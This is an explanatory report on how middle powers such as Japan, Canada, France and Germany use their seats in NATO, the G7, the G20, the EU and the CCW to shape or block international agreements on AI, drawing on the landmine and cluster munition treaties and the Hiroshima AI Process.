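# How middle powers use their seats in NATO, the G7, the G20 and the EU to shape or block international agreements on AI

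## What is a middle power, and which ones sit in several forums at once?

A middle power is a state that has significant diplomatic, economic or military influence but is not a superpower. Common examples are Germany, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Brazil; the superpowers are the United States and China. The gap between the two groups is large in artificial intelligence. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models, and other governments are affected by these systems but have little authority over the companies that make them.

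Many of those governments nevertheless sit in the forums where states negotiate common rules: the military alliance NATO, the G7 and G20 groups of large economies, the European Union, and the disarmament meetings of the United Nations. A few sit in nearly all of them. A member government can propose wording, chair the meeting, refuse to agree, or take a text that succeeded in one forum to another. Middle powers have tried all of these on AI, with very uneven results.

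### What makes a power "middle"

In the sixteenth century, the Italian diplomat Giovanni Botero described a class of states between the great and the small (Patrick 2026, *The Middle Power Moment*). The modern term comes from Canadian and Australian officials of the 1940s. According to *Is anyone a middle power?* (Robertson and Carr 2023), the two governments wanted a part in post-war decisions and argued that states doing useful work for peace and economic stability deserved more recognition than powerless ones. Their bid for representation on the UN Security Council failed, but the term remained in use. Patrick notes that there is still no agreed definition or list of middle powers.

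The most obvious way to identify middle powers is to rank states by material strength. The political scientists Bruce Gilley and Andrew O'Neil put eight great powers at the top (the United States, China, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, Japan and India) and look for middle powers between roughly tenth and thirtieth place. The method seems arbitrary, and de Bhal (2023), in *Rethinking ‘middle powers’ as a category of practice*, asks whether a state really becomes a different kind of state when it drops one place. Robertson and Carr point out that Canada and Australia, the two classic cases, usually rank between eighth and fifteenth, far from the middle of 195 states. Scholars have tended to leave out Russia, Brazil and Iran, which rank close by, and seem to have relied heavily on an unwritten test of whether a state is Western and liberal.

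In 1993 Andrew Cooper, Richard Higgott and Kim Richard Nossal explicitly defined middle powers by their conduct: they work through international institutions, specialise in particular issues and persuade rather than coerce. De Bhal objects that it is hard to think of a state that does not do these things. Robertson and Carr tested the theory's assumptions against two decades of behaviour by six self-declared middle powers (Canada, Australia, South Korea, Indonesia, Türkiye and Mexico). They concluded that the theory no longer distinguished these states from others and recommended that scholars stop using the term. Higgott himself (2026) now calls the "good international citizen" model outdated and says it was overstated from the start. He describes today's middle powers as pragmatists who hedge between the major powers issue by issue. That is the safer expectation for AI diplomacy, where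 a middle power may write a rule or prevent one from being agreed.

Some governments call themselves middle powers. In 2013 Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Türkiye and Australia formed a group called MIKTA on that basis. All five were G20 members that belonged to neither the G8 nor the BRICS group of emerging economies. De Bhal suggests studying how governments use the term. He argues that states with no prospect of becoming great powers use it to set themselves apart from small ones, and that its vagueness helps them do so. Defining middle powers by self-description also leaves out states that want a grander name. Patrick mentions India, which sees itself as a future great power, and Brazil, which prefers "major" or "emerging".

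Writers on AI use the term more narrowly. The policy analyst Anton Leicht applies it to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) does not require wealth. It defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no "frontier developer" but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models. A frontier developer is a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in a 2025 Californian law. Kenya and Nigeria qualify under this definition. France and Canada are boundary cases because the French company Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere both train general-purpose models, though outside estimates put the computing power they use below the threshold.

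Analysts disagree about how far AI changes the ranking of states. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for national strategies that give states more control over the AI they use. It holds that economic size, military capacity and diplomatic reach still matter greatly, but that chip manufacturing, cheap energy or skill in regulation can raise a state above its usual rank. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, goes further. She argues that policymakers should stop measuring influence by economic scale or military spending, because a state's place in the supply chain can give it far more leverage than its diplomatic weight would suggest. Her example is ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips. If Liu is right, the Netherlands deserves more attention than several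 larger countries.

In practice, a middle power in AI is a state that cannot match the United States or China but seeks to affect how others build and govern the technology. France and Britain fit that description more easily than they fit the older ones. Both have nuclear weapons and permanent, veto-holding seats on the Security Council. Gilley and O'Neil count them as great powers for such reasons, while the scholar Roland Paris lists Britain as a middle power. Patrick expects both governments to resist being called middle powers. Seely (2026), a former Conservative MP, describes a debate over whether Britain is a declining power, a middle power or the natural leader of the middle powers. Defense.info's *Residual Greatness* (2026) settles on "high-end middle power". The answer can depend on the subject. France and Britain face the same shortfall as Canada or South Korea in talks on the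 most advanced AI models, but they are among the few nuclear-armed states in talks on keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions.

### The forums

NATO is an alliance of 32 European and North American states. Its founding treaty of 1949 is binding and commits them to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Members also adopt strategies and principles on military AI by consensus, but these are political commitments that no court enforces.

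The G7 consists of the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada, and the EU also takes part. It has no treaty or permanent staff, and the country holding the presidency, which changes every year, sets the agenda. Its members began with economic policy and now issue non-binding statements on almost any subject.

The G20 has nineteen member states, including China, India, Russia and Brazil, plus the EU and the African Union. Its leaders have met since the 2008 financial crisis, mainly to discuss the world economy. *The G20 Summit in South Africa*, an analysis by the Polish institute PISM, notes that G20 agreements are not binding.

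The European Union differs from NATO, the G7 and the G20 because its 27 members make law together. An EU regulation such as the AI Act of 2024 applies directly in every member state, including to foreign companies that sell there. The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, and each government remains responsible for its own national security.

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly deals with disarmament, and all 193 UN members belong to it. It votes by majority on draft resolutions, which then go to the full Assembly. The resulting resolutions are recommendations.

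The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its separate protocols, such as the one on blinding lasers, bind only the states that accept them. The main talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, take place under the CCW. These talks run by consensus and have so far produced no binding rule.

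### Who sits where

All sixteen states in the table below belong to the First Committee and are parties to the CCW. They differ in which of the other four forums they belong to.

| State | NATO | G7 | G20 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Member | Member | Member | Member |
| Germany | Member | Member | Member | Member |
| Italy | Member | Member | Member | Member |
| United Kingdom | Member | Member | Member | – |
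| Canada | Member | Member | Member | – |
| Japan | – | Member | Member | – |
| Türkiye | Member | – | Member | – |
| Netherlands | Member | – | Guest in some years | Member |
| Spain | Member | – | Permanent guest | Member |
| Poland | Member | – | Full guest in 2026 | Member |
| South Korea | – | – | Member | – |
| Australia | – | – | Member | – |
| India | – | – | Member | – |
| Brazil | – | – | Member | – |
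| Mexico | – | – | Member | – |
| South Africa | – | – | Member, shut out in 2026 | – |

The G20 column has several irregular cases. Spain, the Netherlands and Poland have an indirect voice through the EU, and Spain also has a standing invitation. Spain will use it at the Miami summit on 14 and 15 December 2026, though Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez will send his deputy, according to Europa Press' *Sánchez no acudirá a la cumbre del G20 en Miami* (2026). South Africa, which chaired the group in 2025, will be absent because the United States, as host, left it off the invitation list and added Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). The exclusion began with the first preparatory meeting under the American chair, in Washington. The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *S’Africa absent as U.S. hosts first G20 Sherpa meeting* reports that every other member attended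 and that Poland was the only full guest. *The Rules of Trump’s G20 Depend on Who’s Asking* (Averre, 2026) reports that Washington would like to make Poland a permanent member and has also invited many other non-members, including Kazakhstan, Qatar, Singapore and Vietnam.

The G20 has no charter, so no formal rule protects a member that the host dislikes. A seat in the G7 is no safer in principle. The group was the G8 until 2014, when the other members shut Russia out over its annexation of Crimea. NATO and the EU rest on treaties that contain no procedure for expelling a member, although the EU can suspend a member's voting rights. A middle power's seat is therefore more secure in these treaty-based organizations than in the informal G7 and G20, where a year as chair gives it the most visibility.

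### Co-leadership in the EU

France, Germany and Italy belong to the most forums in the table. Within the EU, France and Germany often work out a position between themselves, publish it jointly and leave the other governments to react. This habit is called "co-leadership", though no EU treaty creates such an office. The European Commission has the right to propose most laws, and the presidency of the Council, where national ministers meet, passes to a different member state every six months. The Élysée Treaty of 1963 requires France and Germany to consult each other before important foreign policy decisions, and the Aachen Treaty of 2019 requires them to coordinate before major European meetings. Poland joins them in the Weimar Triangle, which the three countries began in 1991, and Italy joins them on particular subjects.

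The 2020 budget dispute shows the influence and limits of joint Franco-German proposals. In May that year, France and Germany proposed a pandemic recovery fund of €500 billion in grants, financed by common borrowing, which Germany had long opposed. EU leaders agreed to such a fund in July, with loans added, but the Netherlands, Austria, Sweden and Denmark had got the grants cut to €390 billion. When France and Germany agree, their proposals tend to succeed because the two usually start far apart, so their compromise is often close to what the other members can accept, and because most Council votes take population into account.

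### Why 2026

The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, gave the best-known statement of the wider idea at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) declared "a rupture, not a transition" in the world order. He argued that great powers had turned trade, finance and supply chains into instruments of pressure, and that countries like Canada should stop acting as if the old rules still protected them. He said that a middle power negotiating alone with a much stronger state does so from weakness, and ends up competing with its peers to be the most accommodating. His most remembered line was "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". He proposed "variable geometry", a different coalition for each issue among partners with enough in common to act, such as G7 buyers' clubs for critical minerals. On AI, he said Canada was cooperating with like-minded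 democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", the latter being the giant cloud-computing companies.

Much of the speech's impact came from its timing. President Trump was then openly threatening Denmark, a NATO ally, over Greenland, and Internationale Politik's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026) says Carney chose his moment wisely. Berry and Shelton (2026), in *Canada's Carney says world order 'in the midst of a rupture'*, reported that the speech was widely praised but did not impress Trump. There was also evidence that negotiations could go on without Washington. Patrick lists a pandemic treaty that the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025 and a climate conference in Brazil that November, which 194 countries attended and the United States did not. Cooper, in *Carney's Davos Address and the (Contested) Re‐Imagining of Middle Powers*,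 reads the speech as both expressing a demand for middle-power action, created by the rupture, and offering to meet it. By April, the former British foreign secretary William Hague had taken up the theme in *The Future of Multilateralism* (2026), which said it fell to the middle powers to maintain international cooperation and called AI's risks the greatest new challenge they face.

The idea was popular with audiences but worked less well in practice. Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026) argues that Carney had turned a descriptive label into a doctrine, and that within weeks coordination was falling short of it. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran without consulting NATO allies. Middle powers responded with several separate initiatives, including a Pakistani one with Turkish, Egyptian and Saudi support and another around France and Britain. The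 French think tank Institut Montaigne relays the judgement that these were scattered and had little impact. The Australian Lowy Institute makes the more basic objection that ad hoc coalitions cannot supply rules that must be global to work, such as those on nuclear proliferation. Much of AI safety may also need global rules, since a coalition does little about a dangerous model if the country that builds it stays outside.

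### Seat, text and conduct

South Africa's G20 presidency shows that holding a seat, or even the chair, does not guarantee influence. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 and pressed other governments not to sign a final declaration, but, as Patrick recounts, they went ahead anyway. The United States then took over the chair, announced a "back-to-basics" agenda and stopped inviting South Africa. In a statement reproduced by the G20 Research Group, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the South African presidency "an exercise in spite".

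Having a seat, affecting an agreement's text and affecting what states do require different kinds of evidence. A membership list shows who has a seat. Showing an effect on the text requires comparing drafts, or finding wording that one government proposed and others had resisted. An effect on what states do is the hardest to show, because governments like to sign what they already intended to do. Evidence of it would be a weapon that a state did not field, a purchase that it changed or a law that it would not otherwise have passed.

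Domestic law on AI suggests how wide the gap between text and conduct can be. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas of AI governance, such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. International texts usually have less force than domestic provisions. Hague would accept agreements on military technology only with tough inspection, because a state that keeps an unverified promise restricts itself while its rivals carry on.

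Blocking needs to be measured differently from leading. A government that blocks a rule has clearly affected the text, and if it wanted to keep acting as before, it has achieved that too. In that sense, blocking is easier to do and to prove than leading.

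## By what means can a middle power shape or block an agreement?

NATO, the G7, the G20 and the CCW all decide by consensus, so any member can block a text by refusing to agree to it. A government that wants a text adopted but cannot win agreement through threats or payments relies mostly on procedure. It can chair the talks, write the first draft, build a coalition before the talks open, link agreement on one subject to agreement on another, reuse wording that other states have already accepted, or move the negotiation to another forum.

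### Holding the chair and writing the first draft

Governments negotiating in large groups have a reason to hide what concessions they would make, since admitting it gives away something they could have traded. If all of them do this, the talks can fail even when there is a compromise everyone would have accepted. *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (Tallberg, 2006) argues that states give powers to a chair partly to avoid such failures. Delegations tell the chair in private what they could accept, and the chair writes a single text that replaces their competing proposals.

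The chair gains information that nobody else has. It also sets the order of business, decides how often delegations meet, calls on speakers and sums up the results. If several compromises could pass, it can steer the talks towards the one closest to its own position. In a companion book on the EU, Tallberg found that agreements often favoured the government holding the presidency.

Consensus narrows the chair's power because few compromises satisfy everyone, which leaves the chair fewer to choose from. The chair's term is also short, at most a year in the EU Council, the G7 and the G20. Tallberg expects governments to tolerate a self-interested chair more readily when the position rotates, since each will get its own turn. He also describes a rival theory, in which delegations expect a chair to be neutral and stop trusting one that is not.

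A government can write the first draft of a treaty without chairing the negotiations. In October 1996 Canada called for a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Austria circulated a draft within weeks, long before there was a negotiating conference to chair. Maslen and Herby recount in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) that Austria revised the draft twice after meetings with other governments. The final treaty kept the second version's title and much of its text.

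### Withholding consensus

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, introduced the term "veto player" for any person or group whose agreement is needed for a change. In his theory, adding a veto player can narrow the range of changes that all of them would accept but never widen it, and the range tends to narrow as their views move apart. Tsebelis was comparing national systems of government, but every member of a forum that decides by consensus is also a veto player. Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines* describes a fear that consensus in the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing negotiating body in Geneva, would produce only "agreements that satisfy the least cooperative member" on landmines.

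A government that plans to hold out usually announces its condition early, so that the drafters can accommodate it, and saves a formal objection for the end. It may also trade its agreement for something it wants elsewhere. Objecting alone attracts pressure, so a middle power has reason to join a larger objector. Larger objectors were available in November 2026, when opposition from the United States and Russia kept the CCW's parties from agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

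A veto can only keep things as they are, so it is of little use to a government that wants a new rule. Such a government can threaten to reject a weak text, but other members will not believe the threat if they know the government prefers a weak text to none.

### A bargaining example

Suppose, in a made-up example, that three states are negotiating how strict a rule should be, on a scale that starts at 0, which means no agreement. Each state accepts a text only if it is closer to the state's preferred level than 0 is. A state that prefers level *p* therefore accepts anything above 0 and below 2*p*.

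| State | Preferred level | Accepts levels between |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 and 4 |
| B | 6 | 0 and 12 |
| C | 9 | 0 and 18 |

Under consensus, state A caps the text at 4. State C wanted 9 but prefers 4 to no agreement, so its veto does not help it.

Suppose one state chairs the talks and offers the others a single text, which they must accept or reject. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed offers of this kind in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). Under consensus, A would propose 2, while B or C would propose a text just under 4. If two votes out of three were enough, C could propose 9 and B would vote for it, because 9 is three steps from B's preference and 0 is six steps away. The choice of chair can therefore move the result between 2 and just under 4 under consensus, and between 2 and 9 under majority voting, so a presidency matters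 much more in a forum that votes.

B and C could also leave A out and negotiate by themselves. They might settle on 8. To compare the two treaties, let the value of a treaty be its strictness multiplied by the share of the activity that it covers:

- With all three states: 4 × 1 = 4
- With B and C only, holding a share *s* of the activity: 8 × *s*

The smaller treaty is worth more only if 8*s* is greater than 4, so B and C must hold more than half of the activity. Their treaty would be worth 5.6 if they held 70 percent and only 2.4 if they held 30 percent. The threshold is lower when A is more obstructive. If A preferred level 1, it would cap the text at 2, and B and C would need only a quarter of the activity to do better without it. A holdout that wants the others to keep negotiating with it should therefore concede something.

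This model leaves out several possibilities. A strict treaty may stigmatize the activity and restrain even states that have not joined. Some of those states may join later. Members may pay others to join, or an outsider may pay them to stay out. The model also gives every part of the activity equal weight, although a government may care mainly about what one hostile neighbour does.

Finally, it assumes that B and C give up the weaker text when they leave. If that text is already in force and A still observes it, the combined value is 8*s* + 4(1 − *s*), which is more than 4 however small the coalition is. That was roughly the position on landmines in 1996, but there is no equivalent text on autonomous weapons.

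### Building a coalition before the talks open

Supporters of the landmine treaty settled who could take part, and on what terms, before formal negotiations began in Oslo in September 1997. A core group of governments from several regions had been meeting informally to plan the campaign. Austria hosted 111 governments in Vienna in February, Germany hosted 121 in Bonn in April, and Belgium hosted 156 in Brussels in June, where 97 signed a declaration supporting a comprehensive ban. As Maslen and Herby explain, Norway, the host in Oslo, then gave the right to vote only to states that had backed the declaration, so a government had to accept the treaty's aim before it could vote on the details. The rest could attend as observers.

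The rules in Oslo also allowed a two-thirds majority to decide where consensus failed. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, reported that the conference never voted. But because a vote was possible, the chairman, the South African ambassador Jacob Selebi, could look for the majority view instead of a text that everyone accepted. African states made up about a third of the participants, and several of them, including Mozambique and Angola, were among the most heavily mined countries in the world. Together they could deny a two-thirds majority to any concession to the United States, and they used this collective veto to keep the text strict.

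Members of a coalition this broad can disagree on the details. Germany and Mexico disagreed about how to check compliance, and the treaty ended up with what one of Velin's sources called a "loose system". The International Committee of the Red Cross had urged governments not to let verification delay the ban. That was reasonable for mines, which leave physical evidence in the ground, but it would be riskier for military AI, where a prohibited function may depend on software.

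### Linking one issue to another

*Negotiation Arithmetic* (James Sebenius, 1983) describes how negotiators change the possible outcomes by adding or removing issues and parties. Two governments that would each reject the other's proposal may accept both as a package if each cares more about its own. The landmine treaty contains such a bargain. Members that can must help others clear mines and care for victims, so a poor, heavily mined country could expect some help in return for giving up the weapon.

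A member can also use linkage to win concessions in return for lifting a veto. Türkiye held up Sweden's entry into NATO from 2022 until January 2024 while it sought F-16 fighter aircraft from the United States and action against Kurdish militants. The US government approved the aircraft sale within days after Türkiye ratified Sweden's membership. A state that makes equipment other countries need to produce advanced chips also has something to bargain with.

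One limit on linking issues is that a long list can overload the negotiators, as Tallberg notes from earlier work on labour bargaining. Another is that larger states can usually link more issues. A government that depends on the United States for its defence may hesitate to start an exchange in which Washington could bring up troops or trade.

### Carrying wording from one forum to the next

Diplomats call a phrase "agreed language" when governments have already accepted it in an earlier text. A government that wants the phrase in a new agreement can point to the old one, and anyone who objects has to explain why they changed their mind. The landmine treaty's definition of "transfer" came from earlier texts. The UN Register of Conventional Arms had used a version since 1993, and the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines repeated it. Austria then put it into its second draft of the treaty, and the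 Oslo conference adopted it almost unchanged.

Wording borrowed from an earlier text can bring that text's problems into a new agreement. According to Maslen and Herby, governments disagreed about whether a "transfer" of mines required both moving them across a border and handing over ownership, or only one of these. The answer mattered to NATO members whose territory American mines might pass through.

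The ban's supporters also changed wording they had inherited from the CCW protocol, which covered mines "primarily" designed to be set off by a person. That word might have exempted weapons with a second purpose. The Red Cross and the campaigners wanted it removed, and Austria took it out in the second draft. Some governments were uneasy about having two definitions, but no single government could block the change in Oslo, as it could have in the CCW.

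How well the technique works depends on which countries originally accepted the phrase. Wording from a G7 statement puts little pressure on China or India, which had no part in drafting it.

### Moving the negotiation elsewhere

Forum shifting is possible because institutions overlap. Kal Raustiala and David Victor, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), used the term "regime complex" for a set of institutions that deal with the same subject, with none ranking above the others. Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), distinguished between taking an issue to another existing body and creating a new body to compete with the existing one.

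John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos, in *Global Business Regulation* (2000), treated moving an issue from one forum to another mainly as a tactic of the powerful. Their main example was the United States, which moved intellectual property from a UN agency into trade talks, where it could offer access to its own market as an inducement. Middle powers have less to offer, so they need a forum where the number of countries on a side matters.

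Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, list the OECD, UNESCO, the G7, the EU, the Council of Europe and several UN processes among the forums already working on AI. They consider the overlap a strength, since a failure in one forum need not end the whole effort. They make an exception for military AI, where they believe broad consensus is impossible unless the United States and China agree. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties are the best available tests of that view, because in both cases middle powers went ahead without the largest military powers.

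### The landmine treaty

Canada and its partners left the CCW because its consensus rule had just prevented a ban on anti-personnel mines. At the review conference that ended in May 1996, some 40 countries favoured a ban and 57 wanted only limits, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Anti-Personnel Mines around the World*. The conference could therefore adopt only limits, and many diplomats thought the resulting protocol was the strictest agreement possible at the time. That October, Canada invited the countries that wanted a ban to Ottawa, where its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return and sign a treaty before the end of 1997.

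The United States preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, where Russia and China also sat and each member had a veto. Canada publicly supported negotiating on landmines there but never set a firm date. Sources close to the Canadian government told Velin that Canada actually wanted the Conference to remain deadlocked, at least until the separate negotiations on a ban were finished.

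The United States joined the Oslo talks on banning anti-personnel mines late. Near the end, according to Peace Magazine, it demanded exemptions for Korea and for systems that mix anti-personnel and anti-tank mines, a nine-year delay, and a right to withdraw at 90 days' notice or in times of conflict. The other participants refused, and the United States pulled out rather than force a vote it would have lost. Delegates had concluded that China and Russia would not sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future. Weakening the text might therefore have brought in only one large power, and it would have weakened the rule for everyone else.

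In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a group of non-governmental organizations that had pressed for the ban, estimated in 1999 that China and Russia held well over half of the world's stockpiled mines. Judged by stockpiles and the simple test above, the signatories were too small a group, but the treaty covered many of the countries where mines were killing people, and negotiating it outside the CCW did not cancel the 1996 protocol.

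Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) cites the campaign's latest annual report, which says that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiled mines, more than 55 million in all. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

There is also evidence that the Mine Ban Treaty has influenced countries that have not joined it. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), the United States produced no new anti-personnel mines after the treaty, used them in only one isolated incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. It is hard to say how much of this was due to stigma and how much to American military preferences. Either way, Washington could reverse the policy, and in December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new one that lifts geographic limits on the use of mines.

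### The cluster munitions treaty

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many small explosives over a wide area. Some fail to go off and then behave much like landmines. In November 2006 the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions, and Norway invited willing governments to meet in Oslo the following February. Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru were among the states that led the process with Norway. Human Rights Watch (2011) describes the landmine negotiations as the model for it. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a comprehensive ban in Dublin.

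The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, as did several middle powers, including Brazil, South Korea, Türkiye and Poland. Britain is the clearest case of a government that changed course. It had used cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003 and arrived at the Dublin talks hoping to keep two types, but gave them up during the negotiations. By the end of 2023, the treaty's members had destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million munitions.

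Three years after the Dublin treaty, the United States backed a weaker CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. Norway, Austria, Mexico and other states that had gone around a veto in 2007 feared that the protocol would make newer cluster munitions acceptable again. To protect the treaty, they used a veto themselves by withholding consensus, and the talks collapsed in November 2011.

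The ban has had much less effect on states outside it. Russia, Ukraine and the United States are not members. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine in 2023.

### The withdrawals

*Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) points out that Russia's western neighbours joined the landmine treaty one by one even though Russia stayed out. Finland and Poland joined as late as 2012. They all began to reconsider after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty, in March 2025.

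An analysis on ReliefWeb argues that the landmine withdrawals serve more to demonstrate resolve than to add a useful means of defence. Demonstrating resolve was probably part of the motive, but Finland, Lithuania and Poland also plan to produce new mines, according to Abramson, which they would hardly need to do if they only wanted to send a signal.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not let a state withdraw during an armed conflict. The United States had asked in Oslo for the right to do so. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension, but they cannot enforce it. The campaign's researchers found that Ukraine had used mines.

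All five states that left the mine ban treaty border Russia. They feared Russia, which had not joined, and its mines mattered more to them than the share of the world's mines that the treaty covered. No other state has followed them so far, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have recently joined, so the treaty now has 162 members, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). If Russia refused to join an agreement on military AI, the same governments would face the same problem and would probably ask for a right to withdraw before signing.

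## What have middle powers achieved by chairing the G7 and the G20?

Japan has achieved the most on AI of any middle power that has chaired the G7 or the G20. As G20 chair in 2019, it got the United States and China to accept the same AI principles. As G7 chair in 2023, it produced a code of conduct, and several of the largest American developers now report on it publicly. But such texts are not binding. In June 2026, three days before a G7 summit in France, the United States barred foreigners from using two of the most capable AI models, and its partners had to ask it to restore their access.

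### How a presidency makes a text

The incoming chair sets out its priorities around the start of the year. Each leader has a personal representative, known as a sherpa, and the sherpas negotiate the leaders' texts over several meetings. The chair's sherpa circulates drafts with disputed wording in square brackets. Ministers for finance, digital policy and other subjects meet separately and issue their own declarations. When the leaders arrive, they usually have only a few disputes left to settle before they publish the result, traditionally a long communiqué.

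France took over the G7 presidency on 1 January 2026 and, according to the Policy Center for the New South, wanted to make the group a platform for "strategic convergence". But a chair does not control every meeting. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, held a meeting of finance ministers on 12 January, two weeks before the G7's own finance ministers met online, according to a chronology by the G7 Research Group (2026) at the University of Toronto.

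The digital ministers of the G7 (2026) met in Paris on 29 May under France's chairmanship, and their declaration gives a fair idea of what a chair can get. They issued a shared vocabulary for degrees of openness in AI, which suits France because the French company Mistral AI publishes many of its models for anyone to use. They also supported common principles on protecting children online. France got less on two other projects. The ministers only "note" its overview of energy-saving practices and its paper on AI agents, which in diplomatic usage doesn't commit them to the contents.

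A chair can also change the form of a summit's results. When Canada hosted the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, it replaced the long communiqué, which President Trump might have refused to sign, with short statements on separate subjects, including one on AI. Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026), in *G7 France*, count 150 commitments from that summit. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, calculates that 47 percent of the commitments in the leaders' declarations concerned digital matters, the highest share so far.

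The G7 and the G20 have no permanent staff, so they leave follow-up to the next chair, to working groups of officials, or to an outside organisation. Some of the most practical work happens at this stage. Under Canada's presidency, Germany and Italy negotiated a list of the minimum information about components that should accompany an AI system, so that users can quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) reported that the list came out in mid-May 2026, well after Canada had handed over the chair.

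### How the OECD's principles became the G20's

The AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, stem partly from Japan's 2016 G7 presidency. That April, Japan chaired a meeting of G7 communications ministers in Takamatsu, where its own minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed common principles for AI research and development. The OECD then took up the subject and in 2018 convened more than fifty experts to draft principles.

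The OECD's members adopted the result on 22 May 2019. It has five principles for those who build and use AI: AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, be robust and safe, and have someone accountable for it. It also has five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and training. Argentina, Brazil and four other non-members signed up on the same day. Thirteen of the nineteen countries then in the G20 had now endorsed it, all except China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

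Japan chaired the G20 in 2019. Less than three weeks after the OECD adopted its AI principles that May, Japan hosted the G20's trade and digital ministers in Tsukuba, and they attached the OECD's text to their statement. The ministers "supported" the five principles but only "took note" of the five recommendations, which set out more for governments to do. G20 leaders welcomed the principles in Osaka at the end of June and described them as non-binding.

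In the G7, Japan needed to persuade six other governments instead of the nineteen in the G20, and it could offer them wording that was already written. In the G20, China agreed that those who build and use AI should "respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". Beijing probably did not mean to change its conduct, and it accepted the phrase so easily that the principles seem to have demanded little.

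The text has had more effect where other lawmakers reused it. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, and the EU's AI Act closely follows that definition, which helps determine which products the law covers. This influence came mainly from the OECD's drafters, and the G20's endorsement probably had little effect on EU lawmakers.

Canada and France had a harder time creating an institution. Canada chaired the G7 in 2018 and France in 2019, and together they proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the UN's panel of climate scientists. The United States objected that it would duplicate the OECD's work and burden companies, and was the only G7 member to stay out. Canada and France went on without it, but they gave up much of the panel's ambition and settled for a looser body, the Global Partnership on AI, with its secretariat at the OECD. The United States joined only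 after these concessions, in May 2020, shortly before the launch. By then American officials saw the partnership partly as a way for democracies to counter China. It produced reports and projects for four years before it merged with the OECD's own AI programme.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan hosted the G7 leaders in Hiroshima in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. The leaders told their ministers to discuss generative AI, which produces text or images, and to report by the end of the year. Japan called this the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD asked the seven governments which risks and opportunities they considered most important, and officials based their drafts on the answers.

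On 30 October the leaders published eleven guiding principles and a longer code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. The code asks developers to test for risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, protect their models from theft, and help users recognise AI-generated content. Each government could apply the code in its own way, so the EU could continue with a binding law while the United States and Japan relied on voluntary measures. The timing also helped the members agree, because Britain opened the first AI safety summit two days later and no G7 member wanted to arrive without a common position.

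Japan kept working on the code after its term as chair ended, which chairs often fail to do. In May 2024 it launched a Friends Group for countries outside the G7, with 49 members at the start. Italy, the next chair, had the OECD test a questionnaire in which developers describe how they follow the code. The OECD opened the full reporting system in February 2025, during Canada's presidency, and published the first answers that April. The roughly twenty organisations that reported included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and a large group of Japanese companies, among them Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and all the Chinese developers were absent from that first round.

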